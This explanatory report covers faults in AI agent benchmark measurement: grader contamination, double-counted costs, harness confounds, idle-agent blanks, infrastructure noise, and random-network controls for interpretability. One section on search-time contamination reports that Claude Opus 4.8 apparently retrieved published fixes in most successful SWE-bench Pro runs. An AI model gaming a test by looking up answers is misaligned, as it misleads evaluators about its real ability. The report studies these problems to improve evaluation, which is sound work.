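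Automated graders can miss a correct answer even when the output contains one. Zheng and Hsu had one person read all 153 transcripts, and that person judged 72 answers correct. Even with nudges, a simple program that took the last number in the output recognised only 19 of them. A program that looked for the passage most relevant to the question recognised 62, and a language model recognised 70. None of the graders passed a wrong answer. In one case LAMBDA correctly answered 0.61, but the passage-finding program picked out the 2 from a command to round to two decimal places. The human labels are also limited, because they came from one person who could see the automated grades during the first stage of the review.

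Developers rarely publish the fraction of runs that were graded. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. Some counted these runs as wrong answers, but more dropped them without showing how many.

Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and the software crashes on another 20. Counting the crashes as failures gives a score of 40 percent, and excluding them gives 50 percent. When Masters and colleagues kept the agents' outputs fixed and changed only the scoring rules, results changed by up to 20.9 points. On TAU-bench, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

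### Costs counted twice

HAL's cost column had an error in the opposite direction. The software that records model calls sometimes logs one call twice, with an outer entry for the code that requested it and an inner entry for the request to the model's provider. Both entries list the same response and usage, and HAL added the usage from both.

Whether calls were counted twice depended on the harness and the provider. Of the 134 runs with logs that Liu checked, 70 were listed at exactly double their true cost and 46 at the correct cost. Over the 133 runs with usable data, HAL's total cost was 36.5 percent too high. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues had removed duplicate calls when preparing the logs for their own analysis, but the code that calculated the published costs still included them.

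Doubling only some of the costs changes which agents look like good value. HAL's leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, listed Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning at 52 percent accuracy and $149.98, but Liu calculated the true cost as $74.99. The page also listed an ordinary Opus 4.1 run at 50 percent and $69.78. If $69.78 is correct, the extra two percentage points cost about $5 rather than $80.

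### The grader's actions in the agent's record

TAU-bench's environment keeps a list of every action it carries out. The grader replays the reference solution in the same environment, which adds those actions to the same list. HAL then stored the whole list as the agent's actions.

Liu compared these lists with the tool calls in the models' original output and found the grader's actions in 68 percent of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records the agent had called no tools, but the list showed the complete reference solution, so anyone who read only the list would have thought the agent had solved the task.

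Liu tested this explanation by replaying the stored lists to see whether they reproduced the recorded scores. Among records whose reference solution had at least two relevant actions, they did so 70 percent of the time. After Liu removed the grader's actions, that rose to 92 percent.

The actions the grader left behind are a clear case of instrument contamination. They also helped Liu work out which episodes the grader had scored, because it left them only when it ran.

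The fault also matters for log analysis, which many evaluators now recommend. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that testers need to read logs because a pass or fail doesn't show how an agent reached its result. They list several grading faults that people found this way. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16 percent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overly strict limits in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, led to a 17 percent underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Their argument still holds, but a log can mislead if it doesn't show what produced each entry. A researcher who used HAL's airline records to study agents or train new ones would have been using data that came partly from the grader.

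### Each version of the grader is a different instrument

Benchmark developers often correct their grading code after people have published results. τ²-bench lets users regrade old trajectories with new code, which should make old and new scores comparable. Liu regraded trajectories with several versions of the code and found that doing so could change the results in three ways.

The developers announced a correction to the grading code for the banking tasks and warned that scores from before and after it were not comparable. The new code changed some failures to passes and, in the trajectories Liu re-graded, no passes to failures. Even so, it reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise comparisons among 17 submissions and moved gemini-3-flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

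The developers also changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. They listed the changes but did not warn users that old and new scores might not be comparable. When Liu re-graded four older files, 77 of 800 results changed. The score changes ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and gpt-4.1-mini and claude-3-7-sonnet swapped places. A table that mixed old and re-graded scores would look normal, even though only some of its rows used the new criteria.

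The largest error affected telecom tasks in "solo" mode, where the agent also operates the customer's tools. The re-grading command recognised this mode by checking for one agent name. Four files used a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every attempt to use one failed. The command printed a warning for each failure but still calculated a score.

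The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. Liu also re-graded a similar file that used the recognised name, and its score did not change. This control shows that the drops came from the name check, not from a general problem with re-grading.

With clear version numbers, readers can at least see which scores they should not compare. τ²-bench now shows results from versions 1 and 2 on separate tabs. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, now numbers its versions so that a change to the first number means developers must rerun their agents. Version 4.0 included corrections to 19 tasks.

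### What the maintainers confirmed and what stayed wrong

Liu reported the three HAL faults on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that HAL's team had checked its own files, found the same three faults and put notices about them on the leaderboard. This strongly confirms that the faults are real, but it may not confirm every final percentage, because Liu revised some of the figures in November.

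By 3 November, the HAL team had explained the double counting in its cost notes but had not recalculated the costs. On the airline page, it described Generalist's scores as a lower bound and warned readers not to compare them directly with Tool-Calling's. It also posted a notice telling users to remove the reference actions before treating a record as the agent's behaviour. The archived files had not changed, so people who had already downloaded them would not see the warnings.

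The original TAU-bench fault, which lets the grader write to the agent's list, was also still there. Neither the TAU-bench maintainers nor the τ²-bench maintainers had replied to Liu's report. A volunteer had written a fix for the telecom fault, but the τ²-bench maintainers had not adopted it.

Liu expects similar faults elsewhere because other leaderboards combine the same kinds of parts. Any interactive benchmark needs a rule for when a conversation is over, and a new harness may end it in an unexpected way. The argument is reasonable, but Liu examined only two leaderboards, so the audit can't show how common the faults are. Leaderboards with these faults can still be useful, since Liu notes that none of the faults changed which generation of models was stronger, although they did affect closer comparisons of harnesses, models and costs.

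### Automated audits of benchmarks

Having an outsider decrypt archives and replay graders takes a lot of work. Tu and colleagues, who found the mismatch between SMILES and drug names in ScienceAgentBench, automated part of this work with a tool called BenchGuard. It uses a language model to examine, in order, what a task asks for, the reference solution, the grading script, the instruction and the software environment. The model then merges duplicate findings and reports each problem with evidence and a confidence score.

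BenchGuard sorts defects into four categories, with 14 types in all:

| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 3 | It calculates the wrong quantity |
| Grading script | 5 | It rejects valid answers in another format |
| Instruction | 3 | It names the wrong input file |
| Environment | 3 | A required software package is missing |

On ScienceAgentBench, the best single model found 10 of the 12 defects that the benchmark's creators had confirmed. That figure is hard to interpret because the list of 12 came from BenchGuard's own audit and so omits any defect that BenchGuard missed altogether.

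BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provided a more independent test. Experts had separately reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, correcting 24 problems. Five language models together identified 20 of the 24 problems (83.3 percent), but the best single model identified 13 (54.2 percent). Requiring at least three models to identify a problem would have reduced the total to 11.

Pooling the models also produced 383 reports to check, 272 of which did not match any of the experts' corrections. Tu and colleagues judged that 24 of these 272 pointed to serious contradictions, which came down to five separate problems after they removed duplicates. Most of the others were generic warnings, disputes about reasonable scientific choices, or requests for information that the agent would already have.

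Some unmatched reports were still valuable. All five models reported that one reference solution silently left out two samples, an omission the experts had not flagged. The whole audit cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes, and people sorted the unmatched reports in less than an hour.

Repairing the defects raised some scores and lowered others. After the ScienceAgentBench team corrected tasks that BenchGuard had flagged, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 6.5 to 8.2 percent. A further-trained version of the same model fell from 43.1 to 41.2 on a different measure.

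BenchGuard would probably have missed most of the faults Liu found. It examines the files that define a task, but those faults arose when a harness ended a conversation, a logging library recorded a call, or new code read an old file. Tu and colleagues leave interactive tool-use benchmarks to future work.

### Recomputing scores from lower-level records

Liu found each fault by recomputing a published number from more detailed records. To check costs, Liu added up the logged calls twice, once with every entry and once with only the outermost ones. HAL's figures matched the sum of every entry in 133 of the 134 runs, which identified both the error and its cause. To investigate the changes in τ²-bench, Liu installed four versions of the software and combined different grading code with different task data. This showed that code alone had caused the banking changes.

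Running HAL's released code again would not have revealed its faults, just as repeating a lead measurement with the same dirty acid would not reveal the contamination. Liu instead recommends that leaderboards publish a few extra figures and labels:

- the graded fraction for every score
- the ratio between the cost of all logged calls and the cost of the outermost ones, where a value of exactly 2 indicates double counting
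- a label on every action that identifies whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader produced it
- the version of the grading code and task data, with a list of results that changed after any re-grading
- a file of known errors inside the archive, so that it travels with the data

The detailed records may themselves be contaminated. In September, Liu counted an episode as graded only if the reference actions came at the end of the agent's list. But when Generalist transferred a customer to a human, the grader ran before the harness added its closing message. This left the reference actions in the middle of the list, so Liu's rule missed 73 such episodes. The corrected audit compares the list with the model's original output, which the grader cannot write to.

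## Benchmarks whose harness or environment drives the score

The faults Liu found on agent leaderboards distorted the record of what agents had done. A harness can also do an agent's work for it, and then even someone reading an accurate record would credit the model with decisions it never made. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench.

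In ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from a simulated online service that delivers them a page at a time. By design, the service returns temporary errors, repeats some records and mixes in rows of totals. The agent has to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove the duplicates and totals, and submit the cleaned records with a summary and a log. A random seed determines the data and the faults, so testers can regenerate the correct answer.

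On the published leaderboard, the models Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100. A script with no language model scored 96.8.

### How the harness and the grader hid the models

The standard harness retried failed requests, fetched all the pages, removed the duplicates and totals, and submitted the result. The misbehaving service was meant to test these decisions, but the model only filled in a template, for instance by choosing which query to run. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, two unrelated models of very different sizes, got the same score on every seed of one task.

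Separately, the grader checked the form of a submission and ignored its content. It awarded up to 30 points for correctness by comparing only the number of rows with the number the agent had declared. It awarded up to 15 points for robustness if the log mentioned a retry, even if the retry recovered no data.

Zhang and colleagues gave the grader three submissions with equally tidy logs and summaries. The correct records and a set of 2,345 invented records both scored 0.987 out of 1, while a submission with no records scored 0.648. In a similar check on a smaller task, correct records with a contradictory summary lost 0.398 points and scored about 0.58, below an empty submission with a tidy summary.

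### Removing one fault at a time

To separate the two faults, Zhang and colleagues built a second harness and a second grader and tried all four combinations. The new harness left every decision to the model, including writing out the cleaned records and submitting them. The new grader compared the records with the true ones, using a standard measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

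Precision is the fraction of submitted rows that are correct, and recall is the fraction of true records that the agent submitted. An agent that submits 70 percent of the true records and nothing else scores 2 × 1 × 0.7 / 1.7, or about 0.82.

Seven models attempted a task with duplicate records, with five seeds for each combination. With the old harness, all seven submitted identical files, so no grader could have told them apart. The old grader gave every model 0.987, and the new one gave every model 1.000. With the new harness, the scores differed:

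| Model, in the new harness | New grader | Old grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Changing only the harness separated the models' scores, but some of the differences didn't match the quality of their work. Four models that returned perfect data received scores from 0.768 to 0.948. Llama returned nothing correct and still scored 0.523, fairly close to GPT-4o. The scores reflected how well each model had done the work only after both changes.

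The old grader also produced a false finding in one of the team's own experiments. The team had preregistered a prediction that agents would do worse when faults built up during a run than when faults stayed constant at the same average level. Under the old grader, GPT-5 scored slightly lower when faults built up, by 0.011, which met the team's criterion for success. Under the new grader, the same runs showed essentially no difference.

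### What the repaired benchmark measured

After both faults were removed, eight models attempted five tasks with ten seeds each. Their average scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama and Qwen. GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar averages, 0.930 and 0.924, but GPT-5 was less reliable. Its worst run scored zero, while Haiku never scored below 0.787.

When an intermediate harness handled the paging and wrote the final file, Llama collected about 83 percent of the records. When it had to write them out itself, it submitted an empty file. Removing the harness's help had created a new obstacle, so the zeros do not show that Llama and Qwen made bad decisions about errors or duplicates. Zhang and colleagues excluded a sixth task for this reason. It required 750 rows of about 54 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), or roughly 40,000 tokens, but the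 models could output only 6,000 or 12,000, so even a perfect agent could not have scored more than 0.26 or 0.46.

The simulated service also affected the results. GPT-4o solved the duplicates task in 14 of 30 runs. Every run began with a request for page 0, although the pages start at 1. The service rejected the request with an error that carried the same "retry" flag as a temporary fault. In the successful runs, GPT-4o eventually tried page 1. In the other 16, it repeated the request for page 0 four to nine times and then submitted no records. This is poor error recovery, but a clearer error message might have raised the score without any change to the model.

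### When a score belongs to the model

Zhang and colleagues propose a condition for treating a score as a property of the model: the model must make every decision that the benchmark claims to measure. In symbols,

D_claimed ⊆ D_model

where D_claimed is the set of decisions that the benchmark is supposed to test and D_model is the set that the harness leaves to the model. ComtradeBench's original harness failed because its D_model contained none of the decisions about retries, duplicates or totals.

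The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Models must also choose differently from one another, their choices must affect the result, and the grader must give better work a higher score. The intermediate harness let models either retry or skip a page after an error, but they never skipped in 120 runs, so this choice could not distinguish them. If the harness makes some of the decisions attributed to the model, the testers can let the model make them or relabel the result as the performance of the whole system.

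This condition is harder to apply to benchmarks whose creators have not said exactly which decisions they want to test. ComtradeBench may also be unusual. Zhang and colleagues classified the graders of nine benchmarks, partly by reading their code, and ComtradeBench's was the only one that mainly checked form. Another of the nine, ToolBench, relied on a language model's judgement with no correct answer for comparison.

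### Scripts and idle agents as blanks

The ComtradeBench script is roughly equivalent to a chemist's blank, since it produced a score with no model present. An agent that does nothing is a closer equivalent, because a programmer wrote the script's rules and so supplied some of the skill.

Subtracting the script's score from the models' would leave 0.7 points, but that difference would not measure the models' contribution, because the harness had left them almost nothing to contribute. The high blank shows only that the leaderboard could reveal little about any model. A model can also score below the script, as Llama did once it had to do the work itself, whereas a sample cannot contain a negative amount of lead.

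A script can also test an explanation for an experimental result. In a follow-up to the experiment on growing faults, Zhang and colleagues limited the number of requests and cut the limit partway through the run, but only when faults were building up. Three models then collected 4.6 to 8.7 percentage points less of the data, and a script that always retried collected 9.6 points less. The smaller budget was therefore enough to explain the loss, without any bad decision by a model. Interpretability researchers use untrained networks for a similar purpose.

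In the best-known test of a do-nothing agent, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returned empty responses on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that it passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail ones. Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome in those tasks is an unchanged database. Zhang and colleagues separately found that doing nothing passed 5 of 115 retail tasks, or about 4 percent.

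Zhu and colleagues compared the idle agent's 38 percent with 35 percent for an agent based on GPT-4o. The project's page, *τ-bench*, lists GPT-4o at 42 percent in the tool-calling harness, so whether GPT-4o beats an idle agent depends on the harness.

Leaving the booking alone is correct when the rules forbid a change, so these passes are not simply errors. But a competent agent would also look up the ticket and explain the refusal, and the grader requires neither. Subtracting 38 points would not correct the scores, because an active agent can fail a task that an idle one passes. For example, an agent that passes 27 of the 50 airline tasks could have passed all 19 that require no action and 8 of the other 31 (26 percent). It could also have passed 27 of those 31 (87 percent) and failed all 19 no-action tasks by wrongly changing the database. Reporting the two groups separately would show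 which had happened.

Running a blank could also have shown the maintainers of the HAL leaderboard that something was wrong. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that, with the Generalist harness, GPT-5 scored 30 percent on the airline tasks, o3 scored 20 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 16 percent, all below the idle agent's 38 percent. Liu later found that about half of Generalist's episodes had never reached the grader. An idle agent in the same harness would probably have scored close to zero, which would have revealed the missing grades directly.

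Do-nothing agents reveal false passes but not false failures. Zhu and colleagues found false failures in OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, making one agent's score on the browser tasks 28 points too low. Running a known correct solution through the whole procedure can catch false failures, much as a chemist uses a spike to measure yield. Scale AI did this for the second version of SWE-bench Pro, its programming benchmark. According to Morph (2026), a vendor of coding tools, the reference solutions passed all 642 tasks.

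### Has the airline benchmark been fixed?

TAU-bench's maintainers now direct users to its successor, τ²-bench, which includes corrections to the airline and retail tasks, according to the software directory Ecosyste.ms. The scoring rule still allows an idle agent to pass. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build agents, applies the published rule unchanged to 50 τ²-bench airline cases. To pass, an agent must leave the database in the same final state as the reference solution and tell the customer every required fact. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but this doesn't affect the score.

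An agent that does nothing satisfies both conditions on any task that requires no change and no particular fact. No one appears to have published a score for such an agent on τ²-bench, so it is unclear how many of these tasks remain.

Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out the 24 tasks with known problems, but the listed reasons for removing them don't include that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

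### Changing only the harness

Even when the model makes the important decisions, the harness can affect how well it makes them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much-quoted example from SWE-bench Pro, in which agents fix bugs and add features in real software. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks with Scale AI's standard harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

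They took both figures from Morph, whose page still lists 45.9 percent (±3.6 points) but no longer gives 55.4 for this model. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, reports a lower score for the same model in Claude Code, but he works for Augment Code, which makes the competing harness Auggie. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, tested the model in Terminus-2, a harness that provides only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives a result near the top of Joobandi's range.

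| Harness | Claude Opus 4.5 (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's standard harness | 45.9 | Morph |
| Claude Code | 49.8 | Joobandi |
| Cursor | 50.2 | Joobandi |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4 | CAIS |
| Auggie | 51.8 | Joobandi |
| Claude Code | 55.4 | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |

The two results for Claude Code differ by almost 6 points, so the name of a harness doesn't fully describe the test. Excluding the 55.4 result narrows the range from 9.5 points to about 6, which seems a safer estimate for this model, although the groups' settings may have differed in other ways.

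Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark. The improved harness retried failed tool calls, which the minimal one did not, and trimmed the context to what was relevant. The full harness added self-checks, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal (%) | Improved (%) | Full (%) |
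|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. The study's design favoured this result, because the team chose models with similar scores and deliberately made one harness weak. Comparing a strong model with a weak one in two good harnesses could easily show that the model matters more than the harness.

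They also counted six reversals in the ranking of two models. Three depend on a gap of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Averaging two runs reduces this variation, but the reversals are still much weaker evidence than the overall harness effect.

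A harness can also change the measured gap between models. CAIS ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2 and in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The full model scored 50.5 percent in Terminus-2 and the smallest, nano, scored 37.4. In Codex they scored 54.7 and 52.1. The full model's lead shrank from 13.1 points to 2.6, so no single correction for the harness would work for both models.

According to Morph, Scale's standard leaderboard allowed some models 50 turns and others 250. Equal limits do not guarantee equal conditions either. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, compares the two products with METR's simpler harnesses. The experimenter initially gave each model the same token budget in every harness, but noted that Claude Code and Codex might need more tokens to do the same work.

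### Changing only the computing resources

Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed by 6 percentage points (p < 0.01) between the smallest and largest allocations of computing resources, with nothing else changed. That difference is larger than the 4.9-point gap Terminal-Bench reports between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on version 2.1, where both models ran in Claude Code.

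ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the experimenters tried six resource allocations. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented spurious failures, such as the system shutting down a program that briefly used too much memory. Beyond that point, it helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

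More resources thus prevented crashes, which recovered successes that the procedure was losing, much as improving a chemist's yield recovers lost material. Larger allocations also gave the agent a better computer, which may allow it to install a large package or try a slower method. Whether the better computer distorts the score depends on whether the tester wants to measure what an agent can do on a small machine or a large one.

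Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since used Anthropic's method to choose time, processor and memory settings that should not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. This reduced the problem, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or output. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. CAIS takes the simpler precaution of publishing its settings, which were 8 processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and 100 minutes per task.

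### Answers found during the test

An environment can also contain the answers to a benchmark. Han and colleagues use the term *search-time contamination* for cases where an agent's search tool finds those answers, and they measured it in three search agents from the company Perplexity. They counted how often the agents retrieved copies of test questions and answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4 percent of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult expert questions. The rate was about 1 percent for SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, and 2 to 4 percent for the science questions in GPQA.

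On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did better on questions they had found copies of, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the agents on the same questions. Accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percent. Since 3.4 percent of questions were affected, the overall score would change by roughly half a percentage point at most, though copies on other sites could add to this. The problem may also depend on the search tool, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

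The effect can be much larger in programming tests, because developers have already published the solutions. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the code editor company Cursor, used a model to examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The model classified 63 percent of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. The agent usually found the repaired code on the web, and less often in the project's stored history, which included changes made after the bug appeared.

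Jain then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0. Claude Opus 4.6 changed by less than a point. Self-interest on Cursor's part is a poor explanation for the overall finding, because although Cursor has a rival benchmark to promote, its own model's score fell the most.

Retrieving answers raised the score by much less than the share of retrieved answers would imply. If Opus 4.8 could not have solved any of those tasks without retrieval, its score would have fallen by 63 percent of 87.1, or about 55 points, but it fell by only 14. If the classification was accurate, the model could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks on its own. Some of the 14-point drop may also have occurred because the restrictions blocked legitimate uses of the web.

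In one task, the agent tried to reproduce a bug in a program called jq, but the test machine had a newer version in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed it, so it looked for the fix. CAIS now hides the project history and blocks GitHub, where many projects publish their code. According to Morph, Scale's second version of SWE-bench Pro keeps agents offline while they work.

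### Model scores and system scores

People who use these products always use the model through a harness. A programmer choosing between Claude Code and Codex wants to know how well each works as a whole, so a combined score is a legitimate measure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this, but argue that a table presented as a ranking of models must isolate the model's contribution or at least disclose the harness. Epoch AI, a research organisation, labels its Terminal-Bench results as scores for particular combinations of model and agent software.

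The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. In CAIS's uniform harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5. The developers reported 53.4 for Opus 4.6 and 57.7 for GPT-5.4. CAIS's harness is the same for both models but still favors Opus 4.6, because GPT-5.4 loses more when it has only a command line. CAIS's scores are informative for someone who plans to use that simple harness, while the developers' scores are closer to what a customer would get, though the developers' settings may have differed in other ways.

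One of the ComtradeBench results would be useful if it were relabelled as a system score instead of a model score. With the old harness and the new grader, all seven models scored 1.000 on the duplicates task. The result can't rank the models, but a buyer could conclude from it that the software cleans this kind of data correctly with any of them, so the cheapest would do. Relabelling would not make the old grader's scores useful, because a system that invented every record would still receive 0.987.

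## Interpretability methods tested on untrained networks

Scripts and idle agents can show how many points a benchmark awards when no model attempts the tasks. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, run a similar blank by applying their method to a network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are random. This network has learned nothing, so if the method finds as much meaningful structure in it as in a trained network, the method's results are poor evidence of what training produced.

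### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Researchers often call this comparison a "dead salmon" test, after a brain-imaging experiment. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations. They asked it what emotion each person was feeling, then looked for places where the signal during the photographs differed from the signal at rest. A common analysis found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column.

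A typical scan contains about 130,000 small volumes called voxels. The analysis tested each voxel separately, at a threshold that noise passes once in 1,000 tries, so a scan of pure noise would give about 130 false alarms. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, nothing in the salmon remained significant, even at lenient thresholds. All the major software packages offered such corrections, but 67 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 did not use them. The experiment won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

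### Attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders

*Feature attribution* scores each part of an input by how much it influenced the output. For images, the result is often a heat map called a saliency map.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's activations. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.

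A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to express another network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry, called a feature, will correspond to one concept.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which saliency maps, probes and causal methods gave plausible results on random networks. One dates from 2018, when Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported that saliency maps could still look sensible after they had randomised a network's weights. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes, in which every word gets an arbitrary label. A probe that learns these labels can memorise, so its success on a real task is weaker evidence about the network. More recent studies found similar problems with methods that search for the causal mechanism behind a network's behaviour.

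### Probes on a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate. Researchers should therefore state what they are estimating, report the uncertainty, and test the result against a specific alternative. One alternative is that a random network with the same architecture would score just as well. The test is simple:

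p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

The paper applies the test to BERT, an early language model. For each layer, the experimenters trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews using the average activations for 1,000 sentences. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer. But when the experimenters trained the same kind of probe on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, the results for each layer of the trained model were not statistically distinguishable from those for the copies.

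A random network can do well because it still gives each word its own arbitrary but consistent set of numbers. The average over a sentence therefore retains some information about which words occurred, and the probe can learn from the labelled examples which averages go with praise. In that case the knowledge of sentiment is in the probe. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since a larger or more sensitive test might have found a difference, and its lead over the random copies did tend to grow in the later layers.

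In a second experiment, on parts of speech, the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies, but by much less than they beat a baseline that always guessed the most common label.

The third tested whether a probe on Pythia-160m, a small language model, could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the experimenters randomised the layers but kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input. R² measures the fit, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average location. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, although such a gain can be modest if the random networks all score almost alike.

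Much of the geography was therefore already available in the embeddings, before the first layer. But the model had learned those embeddings in training, so the 0.45 is not an unlearned background. This blank is suitable for measuring what the layers add. Testing whether the whole model has learned geography would require randomising the embeddings too.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

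Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models, which are transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they studied.

To score the features, they used a common automated method:

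1. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short explanation of it.
2. The experimenters mark words in further passages, correctly in some and wrongly in others.
3. A language model uses the explanation to judge which markings are correct.
4. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5.

They compared the trained model with three random versions. One was Pythia before training. The other two had new random weights of the same overall size as the trained ones, and only one of them kept the trained embeddings. As a noise control, they also gave the trained network a fresh random vector each time a word appeared.

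| Network | Explanation score | Words that activate a typical feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | well above chance | more varied in later layers |
| Random weights | often similar to trained | one or a few |
| Trained, with noise as input | near chance | many |

The score was often about the same for an untrained network as for a trained one, but it collapsed when each word no longer had a consistent identity. The score therefore depended more on regularities in the text than on anything the network had learned.

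The features found in the random networks were often trivial. One responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. The automated explanation described it as a feature for nouns that refer to people or entities with authority over something. In the trained model, by contrast, a feature in a middle layer responded to phrases about economic development.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy, which is zero if a feature responds to only one word and rises as its activity spreads over more words. Entropy alone isn't a good measure of abstraction, because it was also high for the noise control. The trained model differed in having some features with both high entropy and a good explanation score. These features responded to many different words that had something in common.

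A short piece of algebra suggests why random networks do so well. Suppose an input *x* is a mixture of a few active concepts *z*, so that *x* = *Dz* for some matrix *D*. A random layer that multiplies by *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The same few concepts are still active but in new directions, so an autoencoder can find them again. Real layers are not purely linear, but in toy experiments random nonlinear layers also preserved this structure and may have strengthened it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preservation or strengthening matters more in transformers.

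Random versions of the smallest Pythia models did score noticeably lower than the trained ones, and earlier work on one-layer transformers and chess-playing models had found clear differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average explanation score is not enough to show that autoencoders learn something from trained networks. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

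### Randomising the autoencoder instead

A different blank keeps the trained network and randomises part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They froze one part at its random starting values, either the dictionary of directions or the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. In a looser version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

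| Autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B | Reconstruction | Causal editing |
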